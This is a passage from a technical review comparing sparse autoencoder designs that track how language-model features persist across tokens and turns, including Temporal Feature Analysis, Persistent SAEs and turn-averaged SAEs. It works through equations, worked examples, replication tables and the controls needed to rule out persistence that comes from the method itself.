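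Lubana and colleagues change the encoder itself. They write each hidden state as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, and build both from one dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

The predicted code $z_{p,t}$ comes from an attention layer, a scaled-down version of those in a language model. The calculation has four steps.

1. Multiply every hidden state up to the current one by $D^{\top}$ and set negative results to zero. This gives each token one number per dictionary entry, with no limit on how many are active.
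2. Compare the current token's numbers with those of each earlier token to get attention weights, which are positive and add up to one.
3. Use these weights to average the earlier tokens' numbers. The result is the predicted code $z_{p,t}$.
4. Subtract the prediction from the hidden state and encode the remainder with an ordinary sparse encoder, $z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK.

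Take the word "by" in "Photosynthesis is the process by which". Suppose the entry for plant biology has values of 10, 4, 4 and 6 at the four earlier words, and the attention weights are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Leaving aside the layer's other learned transformations, the predicted value at "by" is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 6 = 8.$$

If the hidden state at "by" actually contains 8.5 units of plant biology, only 0.5 is left for the sparse code, which probably won't represent it.

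The predicted code is the part of the current hidden state that earlier tokens can account for, not a forecast made before the token arrives. The current hidden state helps set the attention weights, and in the version Luo and colleagues describe, the method also scales the prediction to fit that hidden state as closely as possible. The predicted code can therefore change abruptly when the attention weights shift, even if the topic of the earlier text stays the same.

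### The objective and the assumption it keeps

The training objective is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\big\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\big\|^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})\Big).$$

Unlike the standard SAE objective, it applies the sparsity penalty $R$ only to the novel code, so representing a continuing topic no longer leaves fewer active features for the current word. In the earlier example, a topic feature used 200 of a passage's 4,000 activations. With this objective, it would need an activation only where the prediction falls short, such as when the topic first appears.

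Interpreted as a prior, the penalty still treats tokens as independent, but only in their novel parts, so the full codes can be correlated over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts may be correlated too. For instance, after a sudden change of subject, the first few tokens may all contain information about the new subject that could not be predicted from the earlier text. The sparse code would have to represent much the same information several times, although the prior treats each occurrence as unrelated to the last. The independence assumption is most likely to fail just after a boundary, which is the part of the text that matters most for studying topic changes.

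### What each part reconstructs

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and three kinds of standard SAE on a billion tokens from the Pile. One passage of their paper lists layer 15 for Gemma-2-2B, but the training details and the public demonstration list layer 12. The table shows the variance explained in three kinds of text.

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 72% | 79% | 75% |
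| Temporal Feature Analysis, both parts | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| Its predicted part alone | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Its novel part alone | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| A version trained with prediction only | 29% | 40% | 33% |

The complete method matches the BatchTopK SAE. The novel part explains most of the variance, but the predicted part makes up between 74% and 81% of the reconstruction's size. Lubana and colleagues explain that a slow signal can be large yet add little variance, because variance measures change. In the extreme case, a vector common to all tokens would add a lot to the size and nothing to the variance. A standard SAE can supply such a vector through its constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$, but the objective above has no such term. Some of the predicted code may therefore act as a constant and carry no information about the passage.

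The prediction module explained more than twice as much of the variance when it trained alone as when it trained alongside the sparse code. How much of a hidden state counts as "predictable" therefore depends on how training divides the variance between the two parts. Lubana and colleagues describe the parts as competing during training. The sparse code dominates at first because reconstruction is easier to learn than prediction, and the predicted code dominates later. In some runs, the sparse code then suddenly became dominant again, leaving the predicted code useless. They rarely saw this with Gemma but often did with Llama, where changing the sparse code from TopK to BatchTopK solved it. The total loss looks smooth throughout, so plotting each part's contribution separately is useful for detecting these shifts.

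### Similarity to slow and fast signals

The clearest evidence that the two codes have different functions comes from the earlier comparison with the slow and fast parts of the hidden states. Lubana and colleagues also scored their own method in that comparison, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
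| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs mix the two signals, while Temporal Feature Analysis separates them almost symmetrically. Its novel code matches the fast part better than any standard SAE does.

The slow part contains the lowest tenth of frequencies, so its patterns take at least 20 tokens to complete a cycle. The stories were at most about 100 tokens long, so the test covers changes over a sentence or a few sentences. It cannot show whether the predicted code follows something that lasts for a thousand tokens.

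The predicted code is also a weighted average of earlier tokens, and averaging removes fast changes whatever the text is about. A plain running average of the hidden states would probably match the slow part well too, so it would be a more demanding baseline than an SAE. Testing the predicted code against known events in a story would give stronger evidence that it captures something meaningful.

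### The price of a dense code

The predicted code has no sparsity limit, so it is harder to read. Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis on the same 500 million tokens as their other dictionaries. It had 16,384 entries, with 20 active in the novel code. The combined code had about 2,660 non-zero entries per token for Pythia and 3,680 for Gemma, or 16% and 22% of the dictionary. They then measured how much variance the reconstruction explained when it used only the entries that contributed most.

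| Entries used | Pythia, Temporal Feature Analysis | Pythia, BatchTopK | Gemma, Temporal Feature Analysis | Gemma, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 93% | 29% | 72% |
| 320 | 70% | 93% | 37% | 73% |
| All | 91% | 93% | 62% | 73% |

The top 20 entries of a BatchTopK SAE account for nearly all of its reconstruction, while even the top 320 entries in Temporal Feature Analysis leave out much of the reconstruction, especially for Gemma.

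The predicted code is more ordered than these counts suggest. Lubana and colleagues found that it effectively varied in only 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. The two codes also mostly used different dictionary entries, roughly 2,000 for the predicted code and 8,000 for the novel one, although nothing in the design required this. The predicted code is therefore fairly simple, but its simplicity lies in combinations of entries, which have no labels. It works better for measuring whether two tokens share a context than for identifying that context.

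The attention layer is also very large because it works on vectors with one number per dictionary entry. Luo and colleagues report about 1.07 billion parameters for the layer, the total for four 16,384 by 16,384 matrices, while the standard SAE for Pythia has 25 million. This makes the tool several times larger than Pythia-160M, the model it interprets. Doubling the dictionary would quadruple the size of the layer. A smaller layer may be enough, since Lubana and colleagues got similar reconstructions after shrinking the attention matrices, but they did not pursue the idea.

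The gap in reconstruction quality is harder to interpret. The method matched a BatchTopK SAE in the original study but fell 11 points behind for Gemma in the replication. Luo and colleagues used half as much training data and a lower learning rate, and a module with a billion parameters may well need more training than a standard SAE. They also used TopK for the novel code, the choice that made training unstable in Llama. They were comparing the method with their own design, so they had less reason to tune it. Their result is good evidence that Temporal Feature Analysis does worse with a fixed, modest amount of training, but weak evidence about how well it can do with more.

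### Deciding in advance what should persist

Luo and colleagues object that in both designs the researcher, rather than the data, decides where persistent information goes. In the Temporal SAE, the researcher chooses before training which features should persist. If the language model has more persistent signals than the high-level group can hold, some must end up among the low-level features, where no term in the loss encourages continuity. If it has fewer, the spare high-level features will represent something else.

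The assignment of features to high-level and low-level groups also does not always work. Luo and colleagues measured the empirical persistence $R_j(\tau)$ of features in their Temporal SAEs and found that the two groups were not clearly separated. For Pythia, the high-level group had the worse smoothness score, the reverse of the original finding. Being in the high-level group is therefore not evidence that a feature persists, and anyone using a Temporal SAE should measure $R_j(\tau)$ for each feature they care about.

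Temporal Feature Analysis learns its dictionary entries during training but fixes the two roles, predicted and novel, in advance. The predicted code includes both a signal that lasts ten tokens and one that lasts five hundred, without a number for the duration of either.

The Temporal SAE is more practical for following a named feature through a transcript, because its features work like those of any other SAE and need only the current hidden state. Temporal Feature Analysis is better suited to finding where the context changes. However, it also needs the hidden states of the preceding text, and the attention layer that processes them is another component that may fail beyond the training context length, which was 256 tokens in the replication.

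## Choosing a dictionary: a learned timescale for each feature, or one vector per turn

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns a decay rate for each feature, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance which features should persist. The turn-averaged SAE of Der and colleagues describes each turn of a conversation with a single set of features, rather than describing each token separately.

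### A running average for every feature

In a Persistent SAE, an ordinary BatchTopK encoder first computes an activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for each feature from the current hidden state. This token-wise activation then updates a second number, the feature's persistent state $h_j^{(t)}$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)}.$$

The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the state equals the current activation, as in a standard SAE, while near 1 it hardly changes from one token to the next. The decoder reconstructs the hidden state as $\hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}\, h^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}$, using these persistent states instead of the activations.

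Training adjusts the coefficients together with the encoder and decoder. No term in the loss rewards persistence, so a coefficient rises only if carrying the feature forward makes later reconstructions more accurate.

Suppose the plant-biology feature has an activation of 10 at "Photosynthesis", 6 at "process", and 0 at the other three of the first five words. The table shows its state, starting from zero, for a low and a high coefficient.

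| Token | Activation | State with a coefficient of 0.1 | State with a coefficient of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | 10 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| is | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| process | 6 | 5.41 | 1.33 |
| by | 0 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the state follows the activation closely and is almost gone two tokens later. With 0.9, it is steadier but much smaller. Under either coefficient, an activation of 10 adds a total of 10 units to the state over the current and later tokens, but a higher coefficient spreads them over more tokens. Training can compensate with larger activations or a longer decoder column. If the feature stayed active at 10 on every token, the state would approach 10 in both cases, but with a coefficient of 0.9 it would take 22 tokens to reach 9.

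The sparsity budget applies only to the activations, so a slow feature can stay in the reconstruction without counting against the budget at every token. A standard topic feature needs 200 activations to cover a 200-token passage. With a coefficient of 0.918, a slow feature's state halves every eight tokens, so 25 evenly spaced activations would keep it at about half its peak or higher.

Luo and colleagues cap the coefficients at 0.999, which still allows a half-life of almost 700 tokens. The update multiplies new activations by $(1-\lambda_j)$, so a feature with a coefficient of exactly 1 would ignore them and stay at zero. The cap is sensible in either case, but Luo and colleagues give a different reason for it: a coefficient of 1 would turn the state into a running sum that never decays, which would happen only if the update lacked that factor.

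Each feature carries forward only its own past activations, so the method adds only 16,384 parameters to an SAE with 16,384 features. However, it must be trained on unbroken text. Luo and colleagues use sequences of 256 tokens and about 2,048 tokens per training step, so each step covers only eight passages, whereas a standard SAE trains on individually shuffled tokens from many documents.

### Half-lives of a few tokens

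A coefficient is easier to interpret as a half-life, the number of tokens after which half of the state remains if the feature does not fire again:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda_j}.$$

| Coefficient | Where it comes from | Half-life in tokens | Share left after five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.918 | Highest among the published Gemma-2-2B examples, a cosmology feature | 8.1 | 65% |
| 0.703 | Highest among the published Pythia-160M examples, a feature for ethnic identity and discrimination | 2.0 | 17% |
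| 0.445 | 95th percentile in Pythia-160M | 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.338 | Median in Pythia-12B | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.125 | Median in Pythia-160M | 0.3 | Under 0.01% |

In Pythia-160M, at least 95% of features lose more than half of their state by the next token, and even the cosmology feature would keep only 0.02% after 100 tokens. If a slow feature still carries information about an email several hundred tokens after the model read the email, new activations along the way must have supplied it. In that case, the language model kept the information in its hidden states and the encoder detected it again.

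The language model SymbolicLight V1 uses the same update rule in part of its architecture. Its learned half-lives are about 8 to 13 tokens, similar to that of the cosmology feature, and *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) concludes that this part of the model does not provide long-range memory.

The half-lives are compatible with the empirical persistence $R_j(\tau)$, which was still above zero after 512 tokens, because $R_j(\tau)$ also includes any renewal of the signal by the language model. $R_j(\tau)$ also falls quickly at first and slowly later, which a single coefficient cannot reproduce. Suppose the signal along a feature's direction drops from 10 to 3 at the next token and then stays at 3 for a hundred tokens. If the state also starts at 10, a coefficient of 0.3 matches the first drop but leaves only 0.9 one token later. A coefficient of 0.99 makes the state last long enough but keeps it near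 10 at first, when the hidden state contains only 3. The learned coefficients probably reflect the fast early decline more than the long tail.

### What the coefficients depend on

Most features in a Persistent SAE are fast, with a small tail of slower ones. For Pythia-160M, the mean coefficient is between 0.16 and 0.18, and the middle 90% of features lie between about 0.03 and 0.46. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% (164 features) slow and the bottom 50% (8,192 features) fast, but emphasise that these are cut-offs on a continuous scale. Their published Pythia examples of the top 1% include coefficients as low as 0.369, which is inconsistent because the 95th percentile is already about 0.44. The examples may come from a different training run, so anyone reusing the slow group should recompute the cut-off.

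Slow features account for more of the total state than their number suggests. Averaged over a long text, a fraction $\lambda_j$ of feature $j$'s state is carried over from the previous token. The fraction carried over for all features together is therefore roughly the average of $\lambda_j$, weighted by the size of each feature's state. Luo and colleagues measured this fraction at about 0.5 for Pythia and 0.65 to 0.70 for Gemma. The unweighted average for Pythia is below 0.2, so the features that contribute most to the state must be much slower than the typical feature. They may include the frequently active features that track position, which would be worth checking.

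A comparison with $R_j(\tau)$ provides evidence that the coefficients reflect something in the language model. Luo and colleagues divided the features into five equal groups by coefficient. In both models, groups with higher coefficients had a higher median $R_j(\tau)$ that declined more slowly. The running average cannot produce this result directly, because $R_j(\tau)$ uses the hidden states and not the smoothed states. The comparison supports the ranking of features, but a coefficient of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the signal remains in the hidden state after one token.

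The starting values of the coefficients hardly affect the outcome. Luo and colleagues trained Pythia SAEs with all coefficients starting at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and with two kinds of random start. The final medians were all between 0.134 and 0.142. This shows that the distribution is reproducible, but not that a particular feature would get the same coefficient in another run, or even appear in it.

When all features shared one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, so the SAE carried almost nothing forward. The 95th percentile was 0.18 with 100 coefficients, each shared by a group of features, and 0.44 with one coefficient per feature. Most features evidently need to respond immediately to the current token, so a shared coefficient ends up too low for the minority that benefit from memory.

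Training on longer sequences made only a small difference. Between sequences of 32 and 512 tokens, the median coefficient rose from 0.122 to 0.151, and the 95th percentile rose by about 0.11 to 0.50. This is unsurprising with such short half-lives, since a state with a coefficient of 0.5 loses 97% of its value in five tokens. The test is less informative about very slow features because the state starts at zero. A feature with a coefficient of 0.99 needs about 230 tokens of steady activation to reach 90% of its final level, which is most of a 256-token sequence. Short training sequences therefore penalise high coefficients. Sequences of several thousand tokens would be a better test of whether slower features exist.

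Short half-lives make the method easier to use on long transcripts. With a coefficient of 0.918, the last 54 tokens account for 99% of the weight in the running average, so it should work at token 5,000 as it does at token 200. The encoder still has the problems with position and length described earlier.

Coefficients also tend to be higher in larger language models. Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs on seven Pythia models, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.445 to 0.622. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between model size and median coefficient was 0.93.

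They suggest that larger models may devote more features to long contexts, but they did not test this. The fixed budget could also explain the result. Every SAE had 16,384 features and a budget of 20, although larger models have longer hidden states that are probably harder to reconstruct with 20 features. A higher coefficient lets the decoder use features from earlier tokens without counting them against the budget, which helps more when the current 20 are not enough. Raising the budget for larger models until all the SAEs explain the same share of variance could separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the half-life rises only from a third of a token to two-thirds.

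### Reconstruction from a larger state

The Persistent SAE explains 93% of the variance for Pythia and 73% for Gemma, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. In testing, 96% of its features fire at least once for Pythia and 91% for Gemma, so few go unused.

But its decoder uses a persistent state with about 476 non-zero entries per token for Pythia and 560 for Gemma, compared with about 20 for the other SAEs. Many of these entries are tiny because a state shrinks at every token without reaching exactly zero. To test whether the tiny entries matter, Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries for each token. The table shows the variance explained.

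| Dictionary | Pythia, 20 entries | Pythia, all entries | Gemma, 20 entries | Gemma, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 92.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| Matryoshka | 90.7% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| Temporal | 92.2% | 92.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Persistent | 92.1% | 93.3% | 68.9% | 72.5% |

The Persistent SAE benefits from its extra entries on Gemma, although Luo and colleagues conclude that it does not. The entries beyond the top 20 add 3.6 percentage points, three times as much as for BatchTopK, and without them the Persistent SAE falls from 0.4 to 2.8 points behind BatchTopK. Their conclusion is nearly true for Pythia. The Persistent SAE's encoder also activated about 22 features per token in these tests, while the BatchTopK encoder activated 19 or 20. With 20 entries, the Persistent SAE still reconstructs well, ranking third of the four dictionaries for both models, but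 part of its full score comes from using more entries per token.

This matters when someone lists the features "present" at a token. The activations $a_j$ give a short list of what the encoder detected there, while the states $h_j$ give a longer list that also includes what remains of earlier detections. The states are also smooth partly by construction, so a claim that a feature persists should specify whether it refers to $a_j$ or $h_j$.

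### Averaging over a whole turn

Der and colleagues compress the text before the SAE processes it. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, they average the hidden states,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

and train a BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. The average has the same number of entries as a single hidden state, so the architecture and training code stay the same. Their main SAEs use layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and assistant turns from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each has 32,768 features and a budget of 128. Reducing 266 million tokens to 1.58 million turns makes training fast, at about an hour and a half per pass on four high-end GPUs.

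Averaging works as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and removes the fast part. This helps topic features. In the earlier example, a topic that contributed 3 units at every token had to compete with a word-specific feature that contributed 10 at one token. Averaged over a 200-token turn, the topic still contributes 3, but the word contributes only 0.05. Leaving out the topic now adds 9 units of squared error, while leaving out the word adds almost none.

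Averaging still preserves frequent details, however. A punctuation feature that contributes 10 units at every tenth token averages 1, twenty times as much as the single word. *Beyond Token Scale* likewise says that pooling in its own averaged SAE preserves surface details along with meaning. In a short turn, even a word that appears once can compete with the topic again, since it averages 2 units in a five-token reply.

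The average gives every token equal weight, including the outliers that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen models. If one token's hidden state were 100 times the usual size, its contribution to the average of a 200-token turn would be half the size of an ordinary hidden state. Anyone training such an SAE should check for outliers before averaging, because they can't be removed afterwards.

Reconstruction also depends on which speaker's turns the SAE is trained on. At layer 21, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.088 on other assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 0.101 and left the error on assistant turns unchanged. An SAE for studying whole transcripts therefore needs both kinds of turn in its training data.

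### Keeping the detail of individual tokens

A turn-averaged SAE cannot represent differences between tokens within a turn. Der and colleagues tried two designs that keep both token-level and turn-level information.

The decoupled design splits each hidden state into the turn's average and the difference from it, $x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x})$. It trains one SAE on each part, each with a budget of 64 features. The sum of their outputs reconstructs the original hidden state.

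Because of this separation, researchers cannot trace effects from one SAE to the other. If they shift every hidden state in a turn by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too and the differences stay the same. Changing a turn-level feature therefore has no effect on the token-level features, even if the language model itself would respond to the change.

The nested design uses a single SAE with an inner group of $h$ features:

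$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|\mathrm{dec}_h\big(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})_{0:h}\big) - \bar{x}\big\|^2.$$

All features together reconstruct single tokens, while the inner group alone must reconstruct the turn's average. Der and colleagues tried values of the weight $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 4 and set it to 1. In their main version, they give half the dictionary to the inner group.

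The loss resembles Bhalla and colleagues' loss for the Temporal SAE, except that the inner group by itself has to reconstruct only the average, not every token. Its features can still help reconstruct single tokens. When Der and colleagues pooled activations over a turn, about 99% of the top 128 features came from the inner group.

They report the squared error divided by the squared size of the original vector:

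| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary, trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half the features in the inner group | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter in the inner group | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On this scale, an SAE that always outputs zeros has an error of 1. The turn-averaged SAE has a much higher error on single tokens, so it is unsuitable for processing text one token at a time. Unlike the fraction of variance unexplained used earlier, this scale counts any vector common to all tokens as part of the signal, so an error of 0.097 does not mean that the SAE explains 90% of the variance.

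The nested SAE is a good compromise. Its error is 3% higher than the ordinary SAE's on single tokens and 20% higher than the specialised SAE's on turn averages. It also has lower error than the decoupled design on both measures with the same total budget.

The ordinary SAE's error of 0.355 is weaker evidence against single-token dictionaries than it looks, because Der and colleagues fed it averages, which are unlike anything in its training data. A better way to summarise a turn is to encode each token and then average the activations. Since the decoder is linear, decoding the result gives the average of the token reconstructions, in which many of the individual errors should cancel out. *Beyond Token Scale* uses this order for its single-token baselines. This summary would include far more than 128 features, so the turn-averaged SAE would still have the advantage of a short list.

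### Predicting the next passage

A turn is a natural unit in a chat, but books and web pages have no turns. *Beyond Token Scale* averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average, much as a turn-averaged SAE does. Its Cross-Chunk SAE receives the average of one chunk, $\mu_A$, and has to predict that of its neighbour in the same document, $\mu_B$. The loss covers both directions:

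$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big],$$

plus the usual small term to revive unused features.

The best prediction under squared error is the expected value of $\mu_B$ given $\mu_A$. This prediction replaces anything in the second chunk that the first gives no information about with its average, so the objective doesn't reward features for representing it. The objective therefore favors features for the subject of both chunks over features for a name that appears in only one. It also favors features for the chunks' shared language and formatting, a weakness it has in common with the contrastive loss.

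A third version, Joint-Chunk, uses one dictionary for both tasks. All its features reconstruct the chunk, and the first half also predict the neighbour. Since predicting an unseen passage is harder than reconstructing a known one, the paper compares each SAE with a reference model for the same task. Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% as much variance as its reference, but this figure doesn't measure the variance in individual tokens, most of which is lost in the averaging.

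*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one step of a model's reasoning at a time and supplies the earlier steps to both the encoder and the decoder. The features then need to represent only what the new step adds, so the design is better suited to detecting changes than to tracking what stays the same.

### What each design discards

The Persistent SAE and the turn-averaged SAE both smooth over time, but at different stages. A Persistent SAE encodes each token and then averages the activations. If a topic contributes 3 units at every token and the encoder's threshold is 5, every activation is zero and so is their average, however long the topic lasts. A turn-averaged SAE averages before encoding, which preserves the topic's 3 units and shrinks most of the competing signals. This makes it better able to recover a weak, steady signal, although a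 Persistent SAE might learn to amplify the feature enough to pass the threshold.

But averaging first discards the timing within a turn. A turn that discusses photosynthesis in its first half and taxes in its second could have the same average as one that alternates between them throughout. Run length, $R_j(\tau)$, and the exact point of a topic change are undefined within the turn, so persistence can be measured only from turn to turn. The features are also available only after the turn ends. Averaging the tokens so far would give earlier results, but the average of a few tokens resembles the single hidden states on which this SAE fails.

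A Persistent SAE keeps the order of events and can run while the text is still being written. But its coefficients are fixed after training, so a slow feature cannot reset at a paragraph break. With a coefficient of 0.918, about 10% of the old state remains 27 tokens after the feature last fired, which slightly blurs any boundary.

The Temporal and Persistent SAEs are the practical options for following one named feature from token to token, and only the Persistent SAE gives each feature a timescale. Turn-averaged features are more convenient for comparing dozens of turns in a long conversation. The nested version is a reasonable choice if the study must also find the words responsible. The table describes the four main designs, including the Temporal Feature Analysis of Lubana and colleagues.

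| Design | What it assumes | What it learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Adjacent tokens share high-level information, and a fixed part of the dictionary can hold it | Features that are similar at neighbouring tokens and differ between texts | Some reconstruction quality in the replication, and any measure of how long a feature lasts |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | The new information at each token is independent of the new information at other tokens | How to predict part of each hidden state from earlier ones | A short, readable list of features for the predictable part |
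| Persistent SAE | Each feature decays at its own constant rate, unaffected by other features | One persistence coefficient per feature | The ability to reset at a boundary, and weak signals that never pass the encoder's threshold |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The turn is the right unit, and every token in it counts equally | Features of the turn as a whole | The order and timing of events within the turn, and most word-level detail |

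## Ruling out persistence produced by the method, by repeated words or by chance

A Persistent SAE averages each feature over time, and a Temporal SAE trains part of its dictionary to activate similarly at neighbouring tokens. Some of the persistence measured in these dictionaries therefore comes from the method and isn't evidence about the language model. Ordinary SAEs do not have this problem, but their features can still seem to persist because the same words recur in a text, or because one training run happened to produce an unusual feature.

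### A running average is smooth whatever it averages

At each token, the state of a Persistent SAE moves only a fraction $1-\lambda_j$ of the way to the current activation, which smooths out any jump. Luo and colleagues show the size of this effect by calculating the smoothness score (lower is smoother) for both the state and the activation.

| Features | Measured on | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
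| Slow | State | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow | Activation | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast | State | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast | Activation | 0.215 | 0.202 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs score 0.14 or 0.15 in the same tests. The slow features' states are therefore much smoother than ordinary features, but their activations are less smooth. Luo and colleagues accept that the smoothness comes from the averaging. For Gemma, the state's score is 13% of the activation's, the reduction expected for isolated activations with a coefficient of 0.87. The published examples of slow Gemma features have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92, so averaging could explain the whole difference.

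The smoothness score grows with the size of the activations it measures, so high scores don't show that slow features fire more erratically than others. If decoder columns have equal length, a feature with a coefficient of 0.9 needs an activation ten times as large as that of a feature without memory to contribute the same amount at the token where it fires. Run lengths and autocorrelation don't grow with activation size, so they would be better for this comparison.

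However, autocorrelation has to be measured on the activations or compared with the right baseline. If a feature fires at random, with the same probability at every token, the autocorrelation of its state at lag $\tau$ is $\lambda_j^{\tau}$. With a coefficient of 0.918, as in the cosmology feature mentioned earlier, that gives 0.43 at a lag of ten tokens, although the activations have no persistence. To get this baseline for real features, one can shuffle the activations within each text, recalculate the states with the same coefficients and measure the autocorrelation again. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence about the text.

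Averaging also makes tokens on the same subject look more alike. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on different subjects and compared the slow features at every pair of tokens, after subtracting the average over the sequence. The cosine similarity between states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the activations of the same features, it averaged 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 across subjects, a difference of 0.03. They conclude that the state combines weak evidence from many tokens into a clear signal.

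That may be right, but nearby tokens have similar states by construction, and tokens in the same sentence are close together. A simple control would be to cut a passage on a single subject into four parts at arbitrary points and calculate the same gap. Any gap there would come from distance alone.

### Adding a running average to a finished SAE

If averaging explains the results, an ordinary SAE should benefit from it equally. Luo and colleagues tested this on Gemma. They kept the encoder of their trained BatchTopK SAE and averaged its activations over time, using either one fixed coefficient for all features or a learned coefficient for each. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the current subject at each token of spliced exam questions.

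The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random token from a subject above a random token from the other subjects. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Representation | Order in which features were added | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | Random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
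| Fixed coefficient of 0.5 | Random | 58% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.9 | Random | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.99 | Random | 9% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Learned coefficients | Slowest first | 73% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With all features available, the fixed coefficient of 0.9 identifies the subject more accurately than the Persistent SAE (0.91 against 0.83), but its reconstruction explains only 25% of the variance, or 33% after Luo and colleagues refitted the decoder. A running average with this coefficient reduces random variation about as much as averaging 19 independent tokens would, and a subject is easier to recognise from 19 tokens than from one. High accuracy in identifying the subject therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has learned persistent features. With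 a coefficient of 0.99, the average reaches back about 200 tokens. Its score is lower, probably because it still contains much of the old subject after a change.

The Persistent SAE does better when the probe can use only a few features. With the slowest 1% of its features, the probe scores 0.80, close to its score with the whole dictionary. But most of that gain comes from the ranking, because a random 1% of the same dictionary scores only 0.56, less than a random 1% under any of the fixed averages. Luo and colleagues had no ranking for the fixed averages. One could rank ordinary features by the autocorrelation of their activations, average the top 1% with a coefficient of 0.9, and compare the probe's score with 0.80.

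Luo and colleagues conclude that an SAE must learn features and timescales together. The baseline with learned coefficients supports this, since it does have a ranking and still reaches only 0.55. But they fitted those coefficients on 890,000 tokens, compared with about 500 million for the Persistent SAE, so the ranking may be poor for rarer features. Their conclusion is plausible, but a ranked fixed average would be a harder test.

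### A smoothness result that reversed

The Temporal SAE doesn't average anything, so averaging can't explain why its features are smooth. Bhalla and colleagues found that its high-level features were smoother than its low-level ones in both models, as intended. When Luo and colleagues retrained it on the same layers, they measured the same smoothness for both groups in Gemma, but found that the low-level features were smoother in Pythia.

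| Model | Trained by | High-level features | Low-level features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.01 for their scores, which is far too small to explain a reversal. They don't discuss the discrepancy, and its cause is unknown.

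The different weighting of the reconstruction loss in the two studies may contribute to the disagreement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues describe the same weights for Gemma, where the results agree. The language models may also differ. Luo and colleagues used a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated text, and Bhalla and colleagues specify only "Pythia-160m".

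Outlier tokens could explain why only Pythia is affected, since outliers other than the first token and special tokens dominate the variance in Pythia-160M but not in Gemma-2-2B. The hidden state jumps sharply at an outlier, and so do the activations of the features that reconstruct it. If one feature accounted for most of the reconstruction, its ratio of activation change to hidden-state change could approach 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the average feature. A few such features would noticeably worsen their group's average, and which group they fall in could vary between training runs. This explanation is speculative, but it would be easy to check by leaving out the outliers.

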